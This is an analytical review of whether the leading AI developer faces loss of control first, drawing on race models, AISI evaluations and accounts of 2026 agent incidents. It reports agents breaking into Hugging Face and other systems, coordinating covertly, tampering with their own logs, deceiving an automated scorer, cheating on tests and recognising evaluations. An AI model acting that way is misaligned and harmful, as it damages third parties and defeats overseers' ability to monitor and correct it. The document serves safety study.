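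Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a similar race with human players. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Contrary to the preregistered hypotheses, neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor a player's general attitude to risk made a difference. An exploratory analysis of 338 players found that they were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The effect of being behind was statistically fragile, and the players, unlike AI developers, had no safety staff and no reputation to lose.

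In the experiment, winners had chosen unsafe development more often than losers on average, presumably because it moved them ahead. A developer may therefore hold the lead partly because it took more risks, which complicates any contrast between careful leaders and careless followers.

### A timing calculation

In these models, developers choose their precautions. A simpler approach takes each developer's hazard rate as given and models only the timing of failure. The calculation below uses invented rates for illustration and is not a published result.

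Say that a developer is exposed once it has a system capable enough to escape its control. The leader becomes exposed $L$ months before the follower, and their monthly hazard rates are $a$ and $b$. The leader fails during its head start with probability $1 - e^{-aL}$, where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant. If it survives, both developers are exposed, and the leader is the first to fail with probability $a/(a + b)$. Adding the two routes gives

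$$P(\text{leader first}) = 1 - e^{-aL} \times \frac{b}{a + b}.$$

The table gives the result for a follower that is three times as likely to fail in any month as the leader.

| Leader's monthly hazard | Follower's monthly hazard | Lead in months | Chance that the leader fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 2 | 28% |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 12 | 41% |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 24 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 2 | 59% |

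A monthly hazard of 0.02 gives a 21% chance of failure within a year, while one of 0.30 gives a 26% chance within a month. At the lower rates, the leader would need a head start of about 20 months to have an even chance of failing first, far longer than real leads. At the higher rates, six weeks would be enough, slightly less than the median time a model has spent at the top of Epoch AI's index.

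The result therefore depends on how dangerous the systems are as well as on which developer is more careful. If loss of control is unlikely in any given month, a short head start hardly matters and the less careful developer will probably fail first. If it is very likely, the leader may fail before a follower has a system that could fail in the same way. Two people who agree that followers are three times as careless could still disagree about claim 3 because one expects much more dangerous systems.

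The formula covers only one follower, and there are usually several. Suppose three followers each become exposed two months after the leader, and all four developers have a hazard of 0.02 per month. The leader fails first with probability 28%, against 24% for each follower. The leader is therefore more likely to fail first than any one follower, but there is a 72% chance that one of the followers fails first. If the followers have a hazard of 0.06 instead, the leader's chance falls to 14%.

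### Relaxing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that hazards stay constant, that one developer's failure is independent of the other's, that nobody stops, and that the follower learns nothing from the leader. None of these assumptions is realistic, and relaxing them mostly makes the leader more likely to fail first.

Hazards would probably rise as systems improve. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a period that begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the hazard rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. By the paper's formulas, the hazard rises more than elevenfold over those months, more than doubling each month on average.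 Gan presents the figures as a scenario, not an estimate, and takes several of them, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from judgments by the AI Futures Project.

When hazards rise this fast, even a short lead matters. Suppose that both developers are already at risk of losing control, that their hazards double every month, and that the follower is two months behind but three times as dangerous as the leader at each level of capability. The leader's hazard has doubled twice during its lead, so the follower's is three quarters as large at any moment, and the leader fails first with probability 57%. If hazards double only every six months, the figure is 30%. In general, the leader is more likely than the follower to fail first if its hazard grows during the lead by a larger factor than the ratio of the follower's hazard to the leader's at equal capability.

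Independence is the assumption that I would expect critics of any such calculation to attack, so it is worth taking to the opposite extreme.

If every developer's training method breaks down at the same level of capability, the leader is certain to fail first because it reaches that level first, however short its lead and however careless its followers. Companies use similar methods, so the truth may lie between this case and those in the table. If there is a one-in-three chance of such a shared breaking point, and the first row of the table applies otherwise, the leader's chance of failing first rises from 28% to 52%.

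If development never stops, some developer is certain to fail eventually, and the formula gives only each developer's probability of failing first. If all development instead stops a year after the leader becomes exposed, the rates in the first row of the table give a 17% chance that the leader fails first, a 40% chance that the follower does, and a 43% chance that neither fails. An earlier stop would increase the leader's share of the remaining risk, and if the stop came within the first two months, only the leader could have failed.

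If the follower learned enough from the leader's experience to cut its own hazard from 0.06 to 0.02, the leader's chance of failing first would rise from 28% to 52%, even though the leader's hazard would not change. A follower may not learn much from time alone if the lead is short. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds, but two months cuts it by only about 16%. A follower that stole the leader's model would shorten the lead without learning anything.

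### Whether the leader would stop

Several recent papers model whether a leader that sees danger coming would pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that in a winner-take-all race, players deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. Coming second doesn't protect a player, because the loser suffers the catastrophe as much as the winner does.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less uniform result for two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each state either pauses, which is completely safe in the model, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level, both tend to race unless they consider a catastrophe extremely bad. When the gap is larger, there is a range of perceived severity in which the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard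 races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. In that range, only the laggard could cause a catastrophe.

Gan explains why companies might race even though they share the danger. Each of three identical labs counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, while that speed improves its chance of winning the market. They race through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. If one lab slows down alone, the others slow only partly, so its restraint achieves much less than the common rule would. Because the labs are identical, the model cannot show which would fail first.

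*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) distinguishes a leader from a follower. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, so a follower adds no danger while it catches up. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, a laggard can cause a disaster of its own.

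In the cooperative equilibrium, the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up, and then both keep pace with safety research. Whether this is possible depends on the level of danger, which the paper calls the effective hazard. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and $\beta$ the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If the effective hazard is below $(1 - g)(\alpha - \beta)$, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above $(1 - g)\alpha$, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both racing and cooperation are possible.

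One example sets $g = 0.5$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard at 0.9. If the leader expects the follower to race whatever happens, slowing down for a while earns it 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing immediately. The leader therefore races, though it gains only 1.5% by doing so. If it expects the follower to cooperate after catching up, it slows down. But if safety research is too far behind at the start, the leader races even in the cooperative equilibrium, because it would lose too much by waiting.

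Cooperation is harder when companies can develop models in secret. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. With a delay of six months and $g = 0.5$, a company that secretly breaks the agreement gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of danger, cooperation survives only if the delay is short enough, so they suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal research could help. But this version of the model assumes that a system creates no danger until the company deploys it. If internal systems are dangerous too, as METR argues, the company that secretly races could lose control before its rival learns that it broke the agreement.

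## Tests that compare more and less capable models

The argument that the leader fails first is much stronger if hazard rates rise with capability, as they do in Gan's model. Researchers can test parts of this assumption with controlled experiments. These leave little doubt that stronger models can do more harm. Results are mixed on whether stronger models misbehave more often, and are becoming harder to trust because stronger models are also better at recognising tests.

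### What stronger models can do

Ability can increase abruptly from one generation of models to the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and planted no weaknesses in it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of the research systems in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168.

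The conditions favoured the models. Only automated software defended the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which is reasonable in a test of what a model can do, since a copy that escaped from its developer would probably run without them.

Other developers reach similar abilities some months later. In July 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This is good evidence that the leader meets dangerous capabilities first (claim 1), at least for the leading group as a whole.

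It also gives a realistic lead for the timing calculation. Suppose the lead is five and a half months and the follower is three times as likely to fail in any month. The leader then has a 33% chance of failing first if its monthly hazard is 0.02, and an 86% chance if it is 0.30.

### A score for the risk of losing control

Skill at breaking into networks leads to loss of control only if a system uses it against people's wishes and gets away with it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to measure all of this at once. They scored 13 models on three factors, an approach they took from theories of crime that explain harmful conduct by motive, ability and weak control occurring together:

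- Misaligned motive covers exploring beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, seeking power, favouring the interests of AI over those of people, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety).
- Harm-enabling capability covers working autonomously, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- Monitoring evasion covers awareness of the situation, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion and sabotage of controls.

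Huang and colleagues measured these aspects with 29 tasks, mostly from existing benchmarks, and multiplied the three factor scores into a single loss-of-control score, so a more capable model does not always get a higher score. For example, a hypothetical strong model with 0.9 for capability, 0.2 for motive and 0.5 for evasion would score 0.09 overall, while a weaker one with 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.15.

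Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts anything by running the models through 400 simulated cases. These covered 20 scenarios in four areas: a model altering itself without authorisation, attacking competing agents, pursuing a hidden objective, and conspiring with other AI systems. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful objective and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, did not detect it.

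Across the 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, so the score accounts for about 71% of the variation between models. That is impressive for a set of fairly cheap tests, but with only 13 models, the usual formula gives a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.54 to 0.95. When Huang and colleagues compared individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, which accounts for only about a third of the variation. The score is therefore more useful for identifying risky models than for predicting what a given model will do in a given situation.

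In some of the failures, the model seems to be following instructions rather than pursuing its own goal. In the published example of a hidden objective, the agent had instructions to keep a secret copy of some malicious code, and it did so and left the copy out of its report. A model that does this is unsafe, but it has not acquired a goal of its own. The monitor, GPT-4.1, is also old and weaker than many of the models it was monitoring. A leading company could use a better monitor, so the failure rates may overstate how much it would miss.

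The most useful comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which have similar capability scores. Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to loss of control than GPT-5.2, which had comparatively low failure rates. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a difference in monitoring evasion. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model from a company outside the leading group, had higher failure rates than GPT-5.2 in several scenarios.

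Huang and colleagues conclude that capability alone cannot explain the differences in risk. This counts against any simple rule that the leader fails first, and it means that Epoch AI's capability index is not enough to identify the developer in the most danger. A follower's model can be riskier than the leader's even while it is less capable, so the follower's hazard rate can be higher well before it catches up.

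The results for reasoning point the other way. Three of the Qwen models have an optional extended reasoning mode, and switching it on made them more capable but also strengthened their misaligned motives. I find this more informative than the contrast between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro because it compares each model with itself, while those two differ in all of their training. At least one way of making a model more capable seems to make it more dangerous on two factors, capability and motives. All three models came from Alibaba, though, and another company's training might prevent the effect.

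Developers can also lower the risk. Huang and colleagues aimed further training and monitoring at the weaknesses their tests had found, which reduced failures while preserving general performance. This suggests that a hazard rate depends partly on how much work a developer puts into reducing it.

All 13 were released models, and by November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all moved on to newer ones. The study therefore cannot show how a system deployed internally at the leading company would behave, or detect a treacherous turn that happens only in models more capable than these.

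### How often models break the rules

Huang and colleagues designed their scenarios to provoke failures, but AISI has also counted how often models break the rules unprompted in its regular cyber tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as any attempt to reach the goal by a shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules. Every model tested cheated in some runs. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, cheated in 9.1% and 7.8%.

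The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 475 runs, so chance alone could move it by about three percentage points in either direction. This makes the OpenAI models hard to tell apart. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks cheating depends substantially on how a company trains its models.

Cheating can become more dangerous as models become more capable, even if its rate stays constant. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The infrastructure withstood the attempt. A model with Astra's skills might have got in, even if it cheated no more often than its predecessors.

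Later that month, AISI gave seven models a difficult cyber challenge, with 122 runs in all. Some agents went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* gives these counts:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
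| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but this difference is less reliable than it looks. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent's model also mattered less than usual because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. The other five models averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in 3% of runs would probably have no incidents in nine. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also come from different companies, so the counts don't show how much of the difference is due to capability and how much to training.

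AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. Some of the prompts contained errors that made the task appear impossible to agents within its limits. OpenAI points out that nobody had given the agents explicit rules for using the internet. Agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so the errors explain only part of the misbehavior.

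Because the tests ran with the filters off, the counts are a poor guide to what customers would experience. They may better reflect internal deployment, where safeguards can be weaker.

### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors

After the July runs, AISI built a simulation in which agents could do the same sort of thing without harming anyone. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a hard cyber task, earlier attempts have failed, and the internet appears to be accessible by accident. Other AI models simulated everything the agent interacted with. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent would attack its target indirectly, by getting malicious code into open-source software that the target used.

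Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of scenarios. All three models ran without OpenAI's cyber filters, so the missing filters do not explain why Astra did worse. However, AISI thinks the filters would probably have blocked much of this behaviour, so Astra's rate would probably have been lower with them on.

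This comparison is the strongest evidence in the tests that the hazard rises with capability, because all three models come from one developer. But the rates depend on both willingness to attack and skill. To deliver any code, an agent first had to get past obstacles such as the checks websites use to keep out automated accounts, and runs often ended there. A weaker model that was just as willing to attack would therefore have a lower rate. The combined rate may be the right measure for predicting who loses control, but it does not establish that Astra is more misaligned than Sol.

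Clearer instructions made Astra much less likely to take unsanctioned action against outsiders. In the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most often in early tests, it took such action in 26 of 50 runs. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Most of the attacks seem to have depended on ambiguity about what was allowed. The remaining rate of 8% would still be alarming for a company that runs thousands of agents on tasks like these.

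In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The reply was always the same automated message to proceed using its best judgement, which Astra treated as approval in 44% of runs. A person who refused permission might have prevented some of the attacks, but companies use autonomous agents largely so that nobody has to be available to answer such requests.

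OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, and found it significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. However, Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that undercut its portrayal of Astra as far better behaved.

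AISI's results and OpenAI's could both be right. Compared with its predecessors, Astra may respect its limits more often in most work but go further when every permitted route has failed, which is the situation AISI's scenarios recreate. Which model is riskier overall would then depend on how often real work produces such situations, which neither AISI's simulation nor OpenAI's tests establish.

### Why testing gets harder as models improve

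All these comparisons rely on models behaving in tests much as they would elsewhere. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. It warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment.

In a 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often reasoned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model suspecting it was being tested.

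Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) notes that this happened most often in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy.

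Evaluation awareness could hide a rise in misbehaviour as models become more capable. As a made-up example, suppose a weak model recognises 10% of tests and a strong model recognises 40%, and both behave perfectly in the tests they recognise. If the weak model misbehaves in 10% of the remaining tests and the strong one in 15%, both misbehave in 9% of all tests. AISI's finding that cheating has no clear trend with capability is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

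Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse in tests than in real use. Souly and colleagues believe that some of Astra's attacks may have happened because it noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated. A model has less reason to hold back if it thinks the victims are imaginary. Researchers therefore cannot correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave worse in real use than in tests.

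Another approach is to read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. In AISI's study of cheating, models often cheated without reasoning about it in their chain of thought. When researchers asked them afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It accepts that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, and it wants auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

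If tests and monitoring become less reliable as capability rises, the company with the most capable model has the weakest evidence about whether that model is safe, but must still decide how much freedom to give it internally. That would support the leader-first argument more directly than the rates of misbehaviour do. A follower will face the same difficulty when it reaches that level, but by then it may be able to learn from the leader's experience.

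### How a better-aligned model can carry more risk

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to date and also as the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The system card, which covers the model's abilities and safety, explains this by comparing mountaineering guides. A seasoned guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs in more dangerous places. Anthropic wrote that the increases in scope and capability "can more than cancel out an increase in caution".

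A new model can fail less often than an old one and still cause more failures in total if it is given more tasks. Suppose an old model does something seriously wrong in 2 of every 1,000 tasks, and a new one in 1 of every 1,000. A company that gives the old model 1,000 tasks and the new one 5,000 should expect two serious failures from the old model and five from the new one. The new model's failures may also do more damage, since it is more capable and has access to more. Anthropic still put the risk of significantly harmful outcomes from misaligned actions at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

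Verma and Tkeshelashvili object to the comparison because a climber can choose a guide or stay at home. They liken people who depend on AI to passengers on an aircraft, with AI as the engine and partly the aircraft itself. This is a fair point about who consents to the risk, but it doesn't affect Anthropic's reasoning about the size of the risk.

AISI's tests also complicate the claim about alignment. Mythos Preview did not start sabotaging research on its own. But when AISI gave it a record of work in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, mostly covertly. This resembles the step in the misalignment cycle where a model takes over work that an earlier model has corrupted.

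Anthropic's argument explains how hazard rates could rise with capability even if models became better aligned and cheated no more often. But the rise depends partly on the company's decisions, since it could supervise a more capable model more closely or give it no more access than the last one. The argument also applies to followers. A follower whose model was as capable as Mythos Preview but less well aligned would be giving a careless model the hardest and riskiest tasks.

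Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review for Mythos Preview before wider internal use of the model as an agent. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and the most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, during monitored use inside the company.

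## The 2026 incidents, by date and by company

Between April and September 2026, AI agents at several leading companies got into other people's computer systems, or tried to, though nobody at the companies had told them to. Unlike the attacks in AISI's simulation, these had real victims. Their dates allow a rough check of whether the leading developer has such incidents first.

The table lists the main cases in the order they happened, as far as the companies have made that public. It leaves out the July runs at AISI because no developer was in charge of those agents.

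| Case | Happened | Noticed | Made public | Model | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: outside organisations | From April | By Anthropic, in a review after the attack on Hugging Face | 30 July | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model | Breaches of three organisations; malicious software ran on 15 systems |
| OpenAI: GitHub posting | By about 11 May | By OpenAI, date unclear | 20 July | Unreleased | Exposure of private test results |
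| OpenAI: Hugging Face accounts | 13 and 26 May | In part, by an OpenAI team in late May | August | Unreleased | Use of other people's accounts |
| OpenAI: German-language wiki | May | By OpenAI, apparently months before disclosure | Early September | Unclear | Takeover of an old wiki; impersonation of an administrator |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 10–13 July | By Hugging Face by 16 July; by OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Mainly an unreleased model; also GPT-5.6 Sol | Theft of private code, data and credentials |
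| Meta: outside organisation | Unclear | Unclear | Early August | Unclear | Breach of one organisation |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Summer | Unclear | About 25 September | Unclear | Attempted intrusions |
| OpenAI: outside chatbot | 20 September | By OpenAI | By 25 September | In training | Unauthorised queries to the chatbot |

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its records and found that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Press accounts of the breaches differ. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports three breached organisations. Business Report's *How AI is advancing faster than its guardrails* says the model got online three times but breached websites only twice. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters's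 *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

In the GitHub case, a model that OpenAI had praised in May for its mathematics got onto the internet and posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, although OpenAI had told it to keep them private. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later, so the posting happened on 11 May or earlier.

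OpenAI's agents used the German-language wiki to exchange messages about their tasks. According to an account quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), from 26 May they made some edits under a name that looked like an administrator's but had one letter replaced with a near-identical Cyrillic one.

The Indian Express reported that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour in one week in September. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) dates the attempts on government websites to the summer. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes the agent that contacted an outside chatbot during training.

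The table has no row for Google. UKTN's *Rogue AIs are wreaking havoc, what is going on?* and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) both named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August. Pistillo and colleagues wrote in November that the year's incidents had involved all the leading companies, which would normally include Google, so its absence from the August lists is only weak evidence that its agents behaved better.

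### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began as a routine OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had no part in the test.

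Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Agents at OpenAI had been getting round their isolation since May. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces this to an ordinary training task on 12 May, in which an agent needed a file it could not reach. The agent left a note in a shared software store asking other agents to upload the file. Others found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, but the people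 on call advised that it need not be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the people leading the response to the crash did not realise the board existed.

METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, later reconstructed the events of the following week at OpenAI's invitation. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Ajeya Cotra also wrote about Magma and Alex in 2022.

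OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Late on 8 July, one stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help on a new message board. More than 50 agents were using the board within hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent, which had taken over from the agent that started the board, sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those posted while it was active. Some agents persuaded others that were running out of budget to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the group useful information.

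On 10 July agents got Hugging Face users' login details, and on 11 July they broke into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained some of its internal credentials and data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took a private file from a user's account and used accounts on four other services. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

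Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrative access to an OpenAI research cluster. This was a small and temporary version of a scenario Stix and colleagues had imagined, in which a system stays inside its developer's data centres and takes control of them.

### What the agents were after

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as an attempt to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had no need to steal solutions, because within hours of finding each other they had worked out how to generate the flag for any ExploitGym task. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They spent most of their later effort trying to deceive this scorer, and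 seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, so they gained nothing from the attack.

OpenAI's August summary still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. The two explanations are compatible if the search for solutions took agents onto the internet and worry about the scorer then kept them attacking after they had the flags. OpenAI itself gives worry about the scorer as the reason the attacks continued.

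The transcripts include the agents' chains of thought, which give unusually direct evidence of their reasoning. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway because the results might help the other agents. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset considered tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% tampered with it, in small and obvious trials. Whenever they gave a reason for wanting to tamper, it was to fool the automated scorer. None of the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw was about fooling people.

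This fits Cotra's account of how training goes wrong better than it fits Bostrom's treacherous turn. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that attempts to search for hidden files and evaluation code had become more common as training went on. Training had reinforced the behaviour, as in Cotra's example. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during the run. A system preparing a treacherous turn would have kept quiet, but these agents pursued a test score at once, wrote down their plans in plain language and made so much traffic that they crashed a server.

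Some agents drifted from their own tasks and gave up their chance of passing to help the group. This is harder to explain as cheating on a test, because they were no longer doing what OpenAI had asked or what would earn them a reward. OpenAI suggests that the agents' training to work in teams had carried over to situations where they were supposed to work alone.

### How the attack came to light

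Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected.

On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI flagged odd activity in the software store. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and had found the address of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

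The agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, rather than their attack on Hugging Face, triggered the alert. Without it, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports a one-week delay after the event. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the earlier signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company accepts that some of them could have led it to respond sooner.

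### What the investigators could not see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. They had a nearly complete copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, and estimate that these cover a bit over 90% of what agents did there between 7 and 13 July.

The gaps in time and subject matter more than the missing 10%. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, so it excluded the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to examine several topics:

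- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its response had worked.

They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, so they could not see whether it would do the same again. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. They say the text notes every removal that was important to their conclusions, but one note marks the removal of details about how the company trained and used the main model, which bear directly on the cause.

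The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, which is a less obvious weakness. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they noticed only later, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied but are not confident that they would have noticed.

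OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt that the agents received, as Forlini points out. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions in general terms, saying that agents were to use only the specified flaw and would fail if they used any other approach. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder.

### Did the top company go first?

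OpenAI was the first to disclose an incident, on 20 July, followed by Anthropic on 30 July and Meta in early August. This order looks like good support for the view that the leading developer is the first to face loss of control, since Epoch AI's scores put OpenAI first that spring.

By date of occurrence, the order at the top may be reversed, with Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic's breaches go back to April, while OpenAI's agents had reached an outside system by 11 May at the latest. The GitHub posting could have happened earlier, so the two companies may have been level. Epoch also had no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was already using in April. If Mythos Preview was the most capable system in the world that month, Anthropic was both the leading developer and the first to face loss of control.

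The first incident at a leading company happened at either OpenAI or Anthropic, and one of those two was the leader at the time. The dates and rankings don't establish which company it was in either case.

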